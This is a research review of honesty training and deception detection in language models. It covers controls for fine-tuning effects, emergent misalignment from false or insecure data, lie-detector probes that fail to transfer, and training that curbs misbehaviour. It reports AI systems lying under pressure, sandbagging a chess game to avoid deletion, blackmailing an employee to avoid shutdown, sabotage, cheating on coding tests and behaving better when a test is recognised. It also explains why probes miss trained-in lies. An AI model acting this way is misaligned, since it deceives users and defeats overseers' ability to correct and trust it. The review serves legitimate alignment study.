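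### Ordinary chat data as a control

The disputes over split personalities and confessions both arise because training can raise a model's honesty score for reasons other than honesty. One way to test for this is to train the same model on data unrelated to honesty. Casademunt and colleagues, including Marks, did this with models whose dishonesty had not been created for an experiment.

The researchers mainly tested two versions of Qwen3, a model made by the Chinese company Alibaba. These models often refuse or state falsehoods when asked about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests or the treatment of Uyghurs, but they occasionally answer correctly. To build the test, the researchers generated 960 questions on 12 such subjects, kept the 100 that the larger model answered least accurately, and set aside ten of those for tuning their methods. They checked replies to the other 90 against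 more than 1,500 facts from an uncensored model.

It is harder to tell whether these falsehoods are lies than it is in MASK, because a neutral question is enough to produce them. An examiner who took a model's neutral answer as its belief would conclude that the model sincerely believes the censored account. Other evidence suggests that the censored models know it is false. They occasionally answer correctly, and when the researchers asked them to classify their own replies as true or false, they did nearly as well as an uncensored model.

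Fine-tuning on generic honesty data was one of the most reliable ways to increase truthful answers, although no method removed all the falsehoods. Putting 16 of the model's own truthful answers to unrelated questions in the prompt also worked well. Like the question about elephants, these were questions the model had already answered truthfully. This doesn't contradict Marks's condition, which is about training, but examples with no lie to correct can still bring out truthful behaviour when the model reads them just before it answers.

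The researchers also compared honesty datasets from different source models, in one-turn and two-turn formats, and used ordinary chat data as the control. Training on the chat data raised honesty too.

Any gain from honesty data should therefore be compared with the gain from chat data. Suppose, with invented numbers, that honesty data raises a score by 20 points and chat data raises it by 12. Only the remaining 8 points are evidence that the honest content mattered. The other 12 could come from anything the two datasets have in common, such as being fine-tuning data at all. Someone who compared the honesty-trained model only with the untrained model would credit all 20 points to honesty. Comparisons between honesty datasets have the same problem, because one source model's dataset may do better than another's more because of that model's general style than because of the data's honesty.

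The control also casts some doubt on Marks's condition. Ordinary chats contain few situations in which the model would have lied, so under that condition they should have taught it little about honesty, yet training on them raised its score. The condition may be too strict, but it seems more likely that the chats raised the score in some other way, of which there are several.

Further training may simply weaken the censorship. The censorship seems closely tied to the chat format, since the models revealed much more when the researchers had them continue plain text instead. DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, trained a version of Llama to imitate its censored R1 model. This version produced far fewer falsehoods than R1, possibly because the original Llama was uncensored. Censorship of this kind may therefore depend on fairly specific training, which training on unrelated data could partly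 undo.

Another possible explanation is the scoring. Casademunt and colleagues had a model give each reply an honesty score from 0 to 100, based on its accuracy and completeness. They also counted how many of the known facts a reply mentioned. Chat data that taught the model to write fuller answers could raise both numbers without making it any more willing to say what it believes. This is much the same problem as thoroughness in OpenAI's confessions. Casademunt and colleagues also recorded how many replies contradicted a known fact, which is a better measure here because a longer answer has more chances to contradict something.

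The honest content of the training may also not fully explain the rise from 27% to 52% in Wang and colleagues' tests. In three of the five settings, the lies came from recent fine-tuning, and more fine-tuning on almost anything might reduce them. A comparison with the same amount of training on ordinary chats would help show how much of the rise is due to the honest content.

A chat control leaves some doubt, because chats differ from honesty data in subject, length and layout as well as honesty. A stricter control changes only whether the answers are true. *Models don't seem to be dishonest in the way humans are*, which included the same censored questions in its tests, found that training changed the model by nearly the same amount whether the labels were true or false.

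## Whether training on false answers teaches dishonesty

That comparison of true and false labels comes from a July 2026 study of what a model learns from false answers alone. The two researchers wanted to know whether such training teaches a model to deceive or just to be wrong about one kind of question.

### Guessing a blogger's gender

A language model can often guess facts about a writer from their writing, but if the writer asks for those facts directly, it may reply that it has no access to personal information. The researchers chose this case because the model has information that its answers leave out. They used a collection of blog posts that records each blogger's gender. A well-prompted model can identify the gender about 80% of the time in pairwise comparisons.

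Qwen 2.5 32B was given 400 posts and asked to reason from the evidence and commit to one answer about the writer's gender, since a hedge isn't a falsehood. It chose the wrong gender 29% of the time. In one case, it wrote that the humour suggested a male writer and then answered "female".

They built matched training sets from these responses in two ways. First, they sorted the responses by correctness, using the 284 right ones as the true set and the wrong ones as the false set. All the text is then the model's own, but the false set contains the posts that misled it, and many of its errors may be sincere. Second, they made false responses by changing only the last word of the 284 right ones. The post and the reasoning stay the same, but the false conclusion contradicts the argument before it. The two methods have different flaws, so a result that appears with both probably doesn't come from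 either flaw.

The researchers then tested the trained models on unrelated material, including MASK, TruthfulQA, questions with false premises, and tests of sycophancy and social bias. They also used Casademunt and colleagues' 90 questions on censored Chinese subjects. A Claude model judged how far each reply adopted the Chinese government's framing, whether it dodged the question, and how much of the factual record it covered and acknowledged.

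All four training sets reduced government framing by about 14 percentage points compared with the untrained model. The true and false versions had the same scores for framing and evasion. The result was similar with Google's Gemma 3 27B.

### Why the true labels matter

The effect of falsehood is the difference between training on false answers and training on true ones, which is zero here because both changed government framing by −14. Less government framing means a more honest reply, so without the true sets, the drop would have looked like evidence that training on falsehoods makes a model more honest. The more likely cause is fine-tuning itself, which is consistent with ordinary chat data also raising honesty on these questions. On a test where fine-tuning lowers honesty scores, the same design without true sets would have seemed to show that falsehoods teach deceit.

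### Stronger versions of the experiment

A null result can also mean that the training was too weak to change anything relevant, so the researchers tried other versions. Reinforcement learning and DPO on the matched pairs gave much the same result. The researchers also had Claude rewrite answers to reveal an inference the model had privately made, for example that a user asking about an algebra exam was a teenager. Training on these answers had no significant effect compared with training on answers that kept the inference hidden.

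In the most demanding version, the researchers looked for false answers that contradicted information in the model's activations. They sampled 16 answers per post, had a judge rate how persuasive each was regardless of correctness, and kept 34 that were persuasive but wrong. A probe on the activations from before the model began reasoning recovered the true gender for 74% of them.

That is weaker evidence of lying than it sounds. The researchers trained the probe on the authors' real genders, and such a probe can find information that the model never uses. With only 34 cases, the 95% interval is also wide, from roughly 57% to 85%.

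Training on these answers had a slightly different effect. It was the only training that increased government framing on the censored questions. But it didn't change how often the model lied under pressure on MASK, and the researchers did not run all their other tests on it. They suggest that a general habit of deception may require a stable role, private information that lasts over time and repeated success at concealment. None of their experiments included these conditions, so this is a guess. A simpler possibility is that 34 answers were too few, and too mild because the model only half disbelieved them.

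### Narrow training with broad effects

Other experiments show that narrow bad data can change a model's behavior broadly. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code and no warning to the user. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that misaligned answers made up 20% of replies to eight selected questions, but 6% of replies to a wider set of 48 that Betley and colleagues had preregistered.

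*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes two controls from the original experiment. One used secure code. The other kept the insecure code but had the user request it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security course. Neither made the model broadly misaligned, so the insecure code alone could not explain the effect. Betley and colleagues suggested that the educational request let the model explain the code without assuming malice.

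Misalignment in these studies covers much more than dishonesty. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) measured eight kinds of bad behaviour separately, including deception, in eight models trained on 13 datasets. Models with nearly the same overall rate of bad behaviour could behave badly in quite different ways, so a high misalignment score doesn't show that a model has become dishonest.

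Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested honesty more directly, and with matched controls, in *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on correct or incorrect answers in mathematics, medicine and code. In the part of MASK where the model must supply facts, its honesty score was 56.9 after training on correct mathematics answers and 34.3 after training on incorrect ones. For medicine, the scores were 55.1 and 38.0. But in the part about disinformation, the model scored higher after training on incorrect mathematics answers than on correct ones.

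They also used DeceptionBench, which checks whether a model's final output contradicts its own reasoning.

| Training data for Llama 3.1 8B | Deception rate on DeceptionBench |
|---|---|
| None | 26.9% |
| Correct medical answers | 22.2% |
| Severely wrong medical answers | 34.5% |
| Correct code | 24.7% |
| Severely insecure code | 26.8% |

Training on wrong medical answers raised deception by 7.5 points compared with the untrained model and by 12.3 points compared with the matched control. Using a control can therefore increase the measured effect as well as remove it. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports a similar fall on MASK, from 56.3% to 46.2%, after training a larger Llama model on risky financial advice. That fall was measured against the original model, so some of it could come from fine-tuning on financial advice of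 any kind.

Controls also have to match in ways other than subject. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) alternated between training a model on risky and on safe financial advice. At first, 40 safe examples seemed to cure the misalignment caused by the risky advice, and further training on risky advice didn't bring it back. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. Once the researchers matched the lengths, risky advice could misalign the model again.

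### What could make false answers spread

These results suggest several explanations, which make different predictions.

| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Falsehood is enough | Any false answers make a model less honest than matched true answers do |
| Conflict with belief | The effect grows with how strongly the model disbelieves the answers |
| Implied intent | The effect depends on why someone would write such answers, and an innocent reason removes it |
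| Similarity | The effect is strongest on questions that resemble the training questions |
| Fine-tuning itself | True and false answers have the same effect |

The blog experiment is hard to reconcile with the first explanation. The best evidence for the second comes from *Knowingly Wrong* (Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues, 2026), which used false answers with no harmful content. A model wrote wrong answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sport, then rewrote them three times to make them more wrong. When the question was where to see the Eiffel Tower, a mildly wrong answer was Madrid, and a very wrong one was that it floats in the Gulf of Mexico.

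Researchers sorted answers into five levels of wrongness and trained Qwen3.6-27B on each. In mathematics, models trained on the mildest level gave misaligned answers to 4% of unrelated questions, and those trained on the most extreme level did so on more than 60%. Models trained on correct answers stayed at the base rate. The models trained on wrong answers learned to write similar ones, but on multiple-choice questions they still gave the true answer a higher probability. The researchers think this inconsistency causes the misalignment.

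The null result on blog posts fits this pattern. A model can be quite sure that the Eiffel Tower isn't in the Gulf of Mexico, but it is never certain of a blogger's gender, so it disbelieves the false answers there only mildly. Disbelief also seemed to matter in confession training.

Very wrong answers are also very strange, however, and strangeness alone might change a model more. A second experiment by Villegas-Suarez and colleagues controls for this better by keeping the false claim the same. For each of 12 facts, such as the result of the Brexit referendum, they made two sets of false answers to the same kinds of question. For one set, they told the model writing the answers to be incorrect and never admit it. For the other, they gave it a coherent story in which the false claim was true. They removed these instructions before training.

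The first version caused more misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts. Excluding one outlier (Pluto), misalignment in these models rose with how much they still represented the true fact (a correlation of 0.96). A safety filter flagged at most about 2% of either version, so a designer could not have told which one to avoid by screening for harmful content.

This is good evidence that belief matters, but it doesn't rule out implied intent. A simple classifier that counted words told the two versions apart 89% of the time, though only 60% on a fact that wasn't in its training data. Answers written under orders to mislead may therefore contain small signs that their author is lying.

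Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, favour an explanation of this kind. They trained GPT-4o on bad advice in fields such as health, law and car maintenance, and found that an internal feature associated with toxic characters became more active. Strengthening this feature made the original model misaligned, and weakening it reduced misalignment in the trained models. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice, the reverse of what we would expect if misalignment came from conflict with the model's beliefs. Scoring may explain some of this, because models trained on obvious errors gave more absurd replies, which the researchers counted as incoherent rather than misaligned. But a subtle error in medical advice may also look more like malice than an obvious one does.

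If intent matters, explaining the bad behaviour in the prompt should limit the damage. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports that adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts reduced emergent misalignment, perhaps because the model no longer had to change its general character to fit the data. The blog researchers tried something similar when they told the model to play a deceiver, hoping the training would then teach deception, but the instruction had no consistent effect. This is only weak evidence against the idea that implied intent matters, because the instruction also gave the model an innocent reason for the false answers.

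The evidence that an innocent reason prevents misalignment is more mixed than the original controls suggested. When Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on the educational version of the insecure code, it behaved well on ordinary questions but gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the questions had a similar classroom framing. Nadaf compared training a 14-billion-weight Qwen model on the insecure code with and without an educational request. The first training step pushed the model about 7% harder towards misaligned answers when the request was absent. After training, though, the models trained with the educational request gave misaligned answers in 4.5% to 8.0% of cases, compared with 1.8% to 5.2% for the others.

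Strong evidence suggests that similarity to the training prompts explains where the effects appear. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that trained models gave more harmful replies to prompts whose activations, before training, were closer to those of the training prompts. The average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Rewriting advice as code, or code as advice, cut misalignment by about half even though the content stayed the same. Similarity could explain why training on guesses about bloggers barely affected answers about Tiananmen Square, but it cannot easily explain why the two versions of the Brexit data had different effects, since both used the same kinds of question.

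Domingues and colleagues point out that researchers have supported each explanation with different models and data, so nobody can yet test them against one another. A fairer test would use one set of questions and separately vary how strongly the model disbelieves the answers and whether the request gives an innocent reason for them.

Most of these experiments also trained models to imitate false answers, whereas preference training pushes a model away from them. If conflict with the model's beliefs is what matters, a rejected answer that it firmly disbelieves should teach it more about honesty than one it half believes. This is a reasonable guess, but these experiments did not test it.

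### Traces of false training inside a model

Probing the models' activations does not settle the question either. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (May 2026) found that fine-tuning made "honest" and "dishonest" conditions easier for probes to separate. However, the study compared activations from two separately trained copies of each model, one trained on correct answers and the other on plausible wrong ones, so a probe could score well just by detecting which copy the activations came from.

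To check this, the researcher trained two more copies on random data unrelated to honesty. Probes distinguished them with an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00, so a probe can score almost perfectly even when the models don't differ in honesty. The direction that separated these copies overlapped very little with the "honesty" direction, which suggests that the original probes detected more than traces of fine-tuning. But removing those traces made the original probes less confident, so the "honesty" signal was not fully separate from them.

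The probes also did poorly on reworded versions of the original questions, scoring between 0.52 and 0.59, even though they had scored above 0.9 on questions from a different exam. The models in the rewording test may have had different training settings, so the new wording may not be the only cause. Pushing activations along the "honesty" direction changed the share of wrong answers only slightly and erratically, and often made the text break down into repetition.

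The researcher does not claim that the models trained on wrong answers still knew the right ones. If they did not, their false answers would be mistakes rather than lies.

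## Honesty that stays within the situations it was trained on

The uneven results of those probes show that success on one test doesn't always predict success on another. This problem is easiest to study in lie detectors, because researchers can train a detector on some kinds of lie and compare its scores on those with its scores on others. The scores have been discouraging, while attempts to improve models' own behavior have had better results, and it isn't obvious why.

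### Twelve ways to get a model to lie

Hopkins and colleagues suspected that earlier lie detectors had failed because they learned from lies the model would not have told, so they collected lies that open models told under pressure, building about 200,000 labelled examples from eight model families in 12 settings. In one setting, a chess-playing model reads that its operators will delete it if its rating passes 1200. It then picks the worse of two moves and stands by the choice when asked. In another, earlier examples teach the model that a star marks the right option in a multiple-choice question. The model then picks a starred wrong option and justifies it with an argument about the subject, without mentioning the star.

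The researchers identified possible lies much as MASK does, by comparing answers given under pressure with neutral ones. GPT-5 then reviewed the possible lies using the correct answers and changed about 25% of the labels. It changed 46% of the labels for "self-sycophancy", in which a model judges a message differently when it seems to be the model's own.

They chose GPT-5 by comparing five models with a human annotator on about ten examples of each kind. GPT-5 agreed with the annotator on all ten cases of sycophancy, but only seven of ten unfaithful explanations and six of ten games. It was also instructed to count omission, evasion and exaggeration as lying, and not to infer intent. This definition of lying is much broader than stating something that the model being judged represents as false.

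The researchers then fine-tuned Google's Gemma 3 models as lie detectors, which read a transcript ending in a question such as "Did you lie?" and answered with a single letter. Each detector trained on half the kinds of lie, with equal numbers of lies and truths. AUROC on those kinds rose from 0.60 to 0.95. On the other half, it levelled off at 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than the same model managed with only a prompt. Most of the improvement came within the first 400 examples, and longer training did not close the gap.

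Training on more kinds of lie at once did not help with unfamiliar kinds either. How well a detector carried over depended on how similar the situations looked. A detector trained on models denying an ability in one task worked well on the chess games, where the model also pretends to be less able than it is. Detectors trained on some forms of sycophancy worked fairly well on others. But a detector trained on factual lies did not work on role-play, although both sets of scenarios came from MASK.

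The examples that Hopkins and colleagues print suggest how a detector could score 0.95 without detecting lies. In each pair, the honest and dishonest transcripts have different prompts. Only the dishonest chess transcript contains the threat of deletion, and only the dishonest multiple-choice transcript contains a star. If most of the data is like this, a detector can succeed by responding to the pressure in the prompt rather than to the answer. The pressure looks different in every setting, so such a detector would fail in a new one. Testing a detector on the prompts alone would show how much of its score comes from them.

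### Were they all lies?

Hopkins and colleagues offer three explanations for the poor transfer. One is that a model may have no access to the reason for its own answer. The star may have determined the model's choice without leaving any trace the model can use when it explains that choice. Its explanation would then be a sincere but mistaken guess, and no amount of training on the label "lie" could teach the model to report something it can't detect.

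In support of this, they found that models detected lies better when asked about "the AI" in a transcript than when asked about themselves. The comparison isn't entirely fair, though, because the simplest third-person prompt let the model reason before giving a score from 1 to 100, while the simplest first-person prompt required it to answer immediately with a letter.

Another explanation is that some of the labelled lies were automatic. A model that is unsure of an answer may change it in response to the user's wording, without any intent to mislead. A detector trained on such cases would learn to recognize agreement with the user rather than deception.

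The remaining explanation, which is also a problem for MASK, is that the prompt may change what the model believes. A model playing a press officer may represent the company's story as true, in which case the detector would learn to detect a change of role.

All three explanations imply that some of the "lies" were not lies, which would make the labels a poor basis for learning about honesty. However, Qwen3-235B, a much larger model, reached an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99 with simple prompts and no training on these labels, so some general way of reading the transcripts matches the labels in many settings. The Gemma models did not learn this from fine-tuning. Qwen was judging its own lies, which may have been easier to spot than Gemma's, and it may also read transcripts much as GPT-5 does. Even so, the result suggests that the training was at fault as well as the labels.

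### Lying on request

The simplest way to collect lies is to tell a model to lie. Every dishonest example then follows an instruction to be dishonest, so a probe trained on these examples may detect the instruction, or the model's obedience to it, rather than the lie.

*Building Better Deception Probes Using Targeted Instruction Pairs* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) studies a common kind of probe that depends on this contrast. A researcher writes a factual statement, such as one about the size of blue whales, and inserts it as if the model had said it, once after an instruction to play an honest person and once after an instruction to play a deceptive one. A probe then learns to use the model's activations to tell the two cases apart.

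The probe's examples left out the last five tokens of each statement, so they included "The blue whale is the" but not the next word, "largest" or "smallest". This stops the probe from simply learning which statements are true, and leaves the instruction as the only difference between the two examples.

They trained 2,000 of these probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying four parts of the recipe, and measured how much each part affected performance on three deception datasets.

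| Part of the recipe | Share of the variation in performance |
|---|---|
| Wording of the honest and dishonest instructions | 70.6% |
| Layer of the model where the probe reads activations | 2.7% |
| Set of factual statements | 2.5% |
| Which tokens the probe uses | 0.6% |
| Unexplained | 23.6% |

Natarajan and colleagues conclude that the probes detect an intent to deceive rather than the content of a statement. But a probe that detected the instruction instead would give the same result, because it would also depend heavily on the wording of the instructions and hardly at all on the content of the statements. The model also didn't choose to deceive anyone in the training examples, because the researchers supplied its words. They acknowledge that their specialised probes may work because of features of the prompts unrelated to the intended type of deception.

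Only cases in which a request to lie and an actual lie come apart can separate the two interpretations.

| Case | A detector of lies | A detector of requests to lie |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt asks for a lie, and the model lies | Flags it | Flags it |
| The prompt asks for a lie, and the model tells the truth | Passes it | Flags it |
| The prompt doesn't ask for a lie, but the model lies | Flags it | Passes it |
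| The prompt doesn't ask for a lie, and the model tells the truth | Passes it | Passes it |

The standard probe scored an AUROC of 0.984 on a game in which the prompt tells the model to lie. On MASK questions about known facts, it scored 0.374, which is worse than guessing. In one of these cases, the prompt made loyalty to Boeing conflict with telling the truth. The model told the truth, but the probe flagged the answer as deceptive.

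One would expect a detector of requests to make that error, but this doesn't fully explain the score of 0.374. If all the answers were given under similar pressure, such a detector would rate the honest and dishonest ones about equally and score near 0.5. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may treat telling the truth as deceptive when the model's role calls for a lie.

Instructions about specific kinds of deception, such as concealment or lying under pressure, did better. The best such probe for each of ten datasets had an average AUROC of 0.797, compared with 0.689 for the standard probe. However, the researchers chose each dataset's best probe by testing all of them on that same dataset, so some of the improvement is probably luck. One of the datasets has only 54 examples. Probes trained directly on a dataset scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten, so near-perfect scores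 were easy to get on familiar material, as with the Gemma detectors.

### Lies that nobody asked for

In *Did you lie?*, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute tested lie detectors on models that lie without being told to. They first had to find models that demonstrably believed the opposite of what they said, because a model trained to call the sky green might have come to believe it, or might produce the words automatically. They examined seven families of existing model organisms and found only limited evidence of a hidden belief in most of them.

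They therefore trained 13 of their own, using two Qwen models with 27 billion weights. Some of these infer the user's gender and use it in their answers, but deny knowing it when asked. The secret appears openly in their chain of thought. The researchers checked that the models acted on it in new tasks that didn't ask about it directly.

They compared four detectors. One was a model that read the chain of thought, two were probes, and one looked for telltale patterns in a model's answers to unrelated questions. Across 31 models of widely varying sizes, all four tended to work better on more capable models when prompts told the models to lie. When the lying came from training, the three detectors that didn't read the chain of thought did much worse. Their median balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on lies and on truths, fell from between 0.81 and 0.85 to between 0.50 and 0.65,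 where 0.50 is guessing. A probe built from honest and dishonest instructions, the kind that Natarajan and colleagues examined, scored 0.52.

This seems to support the view that such a probe detects requests to lie. But the probe also failed when the researchers used prompts to produce the gender secret, so the absence of a request can't be the whole explanation. The institute's new probe, which reads the model's activations after someone asks whether it lied, worked when a prompt produced the secret but not when training did. Fine-tuning itself seems to have broken it. Honesty training may also change the activations that a probe depends on, so a probe may be unreliable for checking the results of that training.

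The detector that read the chain of thought stayed at 0.82. It had an advantage because the researchers had used the chain of thought to verify the hidden beliefs. Chain-of-thought evidence may also be getting scarcer. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

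Without any special training, Llama 3.3 70B falsely admitted to having hidden goals, being trained to conceal things or gaming its tests on 17% to 27% of the institute's questions. A confession from such a model is therefore weak evidence that it was hiding anything.

### Resisting temptation and explaining why

Detecting lies is a different skill from not telling them, and training a model's own conduct has sometimes generalized much further. Most of the evidence concerns misbehaviour in general rather than honesty. In an earlier Anthropic test, a model reads company emails showing that an employee plans to shut the model down and is hiding an affair. Claude 4 models sometimes tried to blackmail the employee.

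*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways to stop this. It measured how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in scenarios that tempted it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Framing someone is the closest of the three to lying.

| Further training of Claude Sonnet 4 | Approximate size of the data, in tokens | Rate of misbehaviour |
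|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Similar temptations, which the assistant resists | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar temptations, which it resists while discussing its ethics | 30 million | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | 1% |

In the second row, misbehaviour fell by only seven percentage points, which is surprising because every example showed an assistant behaving well in a situation much like the test. As with Marks's question about elephants and mice, there may have been little to correct, because Claude already resisted about 78% of the time.

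To get responses with more ethical reasoning, the researchers added text to the system prompt, such as a statement that the model was deeply opposed to deception. They deleted this text before training. The assistant resisted in both datasets, so the difference between 15% and 3% can't come from the actions alone. It may come from the reasons given in the responses. It may also come from training on text that was less like the model's usual writing, which would change the weights more whatever the text said.

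A variant suggests that it matters how strongly the prompt encourages misbehaviour. The researchers put a prompt telling the model to "stop at nothing" before very well-behaved responses, and this reduced misbehaviour further. This fits the condition that Marks proposed for self-report training, because the prompt makes misbehaviour more likely.

The advice data provides the strongest evidence of transfer. In that data, a user is tempted to break a rule or avoid oversight and the assistant only has to talk about it, whereas in the test the assistant itself is tempted and can act. Training on the advice data still worked as well as training on 28 times as much data that resembled the test, and the model trained on advice also did better on a broader automated audit.

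That broader audit matters because training on the test situations can make the test less informative. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on invented temptations of this kind, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations very different from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, a later model.

The new subject matter alone doesn't explain why the advice worked. To build the dataset, Claude drafted each response and then rewrote it to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Without the rewrite, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%, hardly better than with no training. The rewriting could have improved the advice itself as well as the reasons given for it, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reasons.

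### Stories and documents

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories in which AI characters behave well. The stories describe the characters' thoughts as well as their actions, and many are about undramatic events, such as a difficult conversation. Training on a large set of both lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and further reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness did not undo the improvement.

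After this training, models gave different answers about "Claude's" beliefs than about their own, which is a concern for honesty. A model can apparently learn to report accurately what Claude is supposed to think without reporting the same beliefs as its own.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports much less encouraging results from training on documents. The researchers trained a model about the size of o4-mini on documents about either well-behaved or badly behaved AI, then put it through an imitation of OpenAI's usual later training. The two kinds of documents had different effects in tests that closely resembled them. In ordinary chat tests, both kinds improved the model's behavior by a similar amount compared with using no such documents. Neither kind made a difference in tests where the model acted as an agent.

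The chat result resembles the experiment on bloggers' gender, in which true and false answers had the same effect. Kutasov and colleagues compared their documents with no documents, so some of the improvement might have come from training on any text about how AI behaves. The two teams also used different models and later training, and OpenAI found that more reinforcement learning outweighed the effect of the documents.

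Another Anthropic project from May 2026 used a better comparison for this question. Researchers gave two models different documents explaining how they should behave, then fine-tuned both on identical examples. The models generalized to different values, so the content of the documents must have affected what the models learned from the examples.

Contrast pairs such as "Saturn" and "Jupiter" could teach a model either accuracy or honesty. Documents explaining that the model should report its own beliefs, even when they may be wrong, might make it more likely to learn honesty. None of these studies tested this with honesty pairs.

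### Rewarding good traits

In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI used rewards instead of examples. They generated difficult conversations to test 15 traits, including truthfulness, openness to correction and fairness, in 12 areas such as health, law and engineering. Each conversation had its own criteria for a good answer. In one test conversation, a user asked for a paragraph presenting a hospital explosion as a confirmed airstrike, though no independent expert had examined the crater. A model without this training described the crater anyway, while the trained model separated what was known from what people had alleged.

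These conversations made up 5% of the training, and the other 95% was ordinary reinforcement learning. A comparison model received the same amount of training without these conversations. The trait-trained model did better on 44 of 53 outside tests, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. The improvement was statistically clear on 30 tests, while results on three were clearly worse.

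The tests that improved included MASK and DeceptionBench, which come closest to measuring honesty. But evasive answers can raise a model's MASK score, and the trained model refused 23.9% of the time across the alignment tests, up from 13.2%. On questions that neither model refused, the trained model still did better on 19 of 20 tests, so refusals can't explain the overall pattern.

A model might also behave better only because it recognises a test. To check this, Jagadeesh and colleagues looked at 16 tests based on real use, and the trained model did better on 14 of them. The average gain on these tests was 3.6 points, which implies a gain of about 11.5 points on the other 37. Real conversations may leave less room for improvement, but the difference would also fit a model that behaves best when the situation looks like a test.

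Two further experiments tested which parts of the training mattered. In one, the researchers used only health conversations, and the model improved on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health. For example, it became less likely to cheat on impossible coding tasks, and its score on that test rose from 0.136 to 0.400. In the other, they used the full set of conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and following instructions instead of the traits. None of the ten tests they checked improved significantly, whereas rewarding the traits had improved seven of them.

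The special conversations also seemed to make good behaviour harder to undo. After further training on bad medical advice, the trait-trained model's score on a general test of misalignment fell by 0.08, compared with 0.36 for an earlier version. But the earlier version had not gone through any reinforcement learning, so ordinary reinforcement learning might explain part of the difference.

OpenAI did not release the details of its training data. *Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, December 2026) built an open version and reproduced the main results on GPT-OSS-20B, one of OpenAI's open models. The trained model improved on the traits in areas outside the training data and on general alignment tests, and a prompt describing a harmful character was less likely to make it misbehave.

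The effects were much weaker on other models, including Nemotron-3.5-Lightning-30B-A3B and Inkling-2-Small. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their synthetic data was not good enough to teach these models much, and that newer models have less room to improve. Both explanations are plausible. It may also matter that the one clear success was on an OpenAI model, as in the original work, but with so few models the pattern could easily be chance.

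People within Anthropic also disagree. In December 2026, seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, Lindsey wrote for the company's interpretability team that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is an informed judgment from a team that investigates real failures, not the result of one experiment.

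A separate Anthropic project provides evidence that training can transfer more widely. AI agents repeatedly proposed training methods to address ten kinds of misbehaviour and tested them on safety benchmarks. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used and on models up to 4.7 times larger. The two views are compatible if methods that transfer well exist but take a lot of searching to find.

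### Why more variety helped conduct but not lie detectors

Part of the contrast comes from how the researchers measured success. Hopkins and colleagues compared performance on unfamiliar lies with near-perfect performance on familiar ones and found a large gap. Jagadeesh and colleagues mainly asked whether results on unfamiliar tests improved at all. Their model gained 20 points on the researchers' own trait tests and about 9 on outside tests, so much of its improvement also failed to carry over. The lie detectors improved a little on unfamiliar lies too, and would count as a weak success by Jagadeesh and colleagues' more generous standard.

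Variety also improved conduct less than the main results suggest. In these experiments, what the researchers rewarded or demonstrated mattered more than how many situations they covered. Training on health conversations alone improved conduct broadly, while training on all 12 areas achieved little when the reward was for general helpfulness. Training on advice about many different dilemmas barely helped until Claude rewrote the responses.

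Kutasov and colleagues tested variety more directly. They took ordinary safety conversations and added longer, more varied system prompts and descriptions of tools the model had no use for, but kept the users' requests the same. Misbehaviour in the temptation scenarios fell slightly faster with these additions, and the difference was statistically significant. This is decent evidence that variety of form helps, but it doesn't separate the effect of the tools from that of the system prompts.

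The lie detectors' training data may have had the wrong kind of variety. Suppose a dataset has six kinds of lie, each with its own giveaway, such as a star or a threat of deletion. A detector can learn the six giveaways and label every example correctly, yet learn nothing that helps it detect a seventh kind. A detector stops relying on a giveaway only when the giveaway also appears in honest examples. The training data would need to include a model that plays its best chess despite the threat, or one that agrees with a user who is right, and combining kinds of lie doesn't provide such examples.

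Reinforcement learning avoids part of this problem. In the open replication, the training compared the rewards of 16 responses to the same prompt, so the effect of a threat or a star in the prompt would cancel out. The lie detectors processed each transcript separately, so they could use the prompt. Reinforcement learning can still teach a model to behave well only after certain kinds of prompt, which is the narrowness Lindsey describes. None of these studies tested whether this difference in training explains the difference in transfer.

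The length of each answer could also matter. Many rules produce the right letter when the question is "Did you lie?", but far fewer produce a sensible paragraph about why blackmail is wrong. The drop in Claude's misbehaviour from 15% to 3% fits this idea. Hopkins and colleagues deliberately trained their detectors to answer with a single letter. A natural next test would be to train the same detectors to point to the false statement and explain how the model's neutral answer contradicts it.

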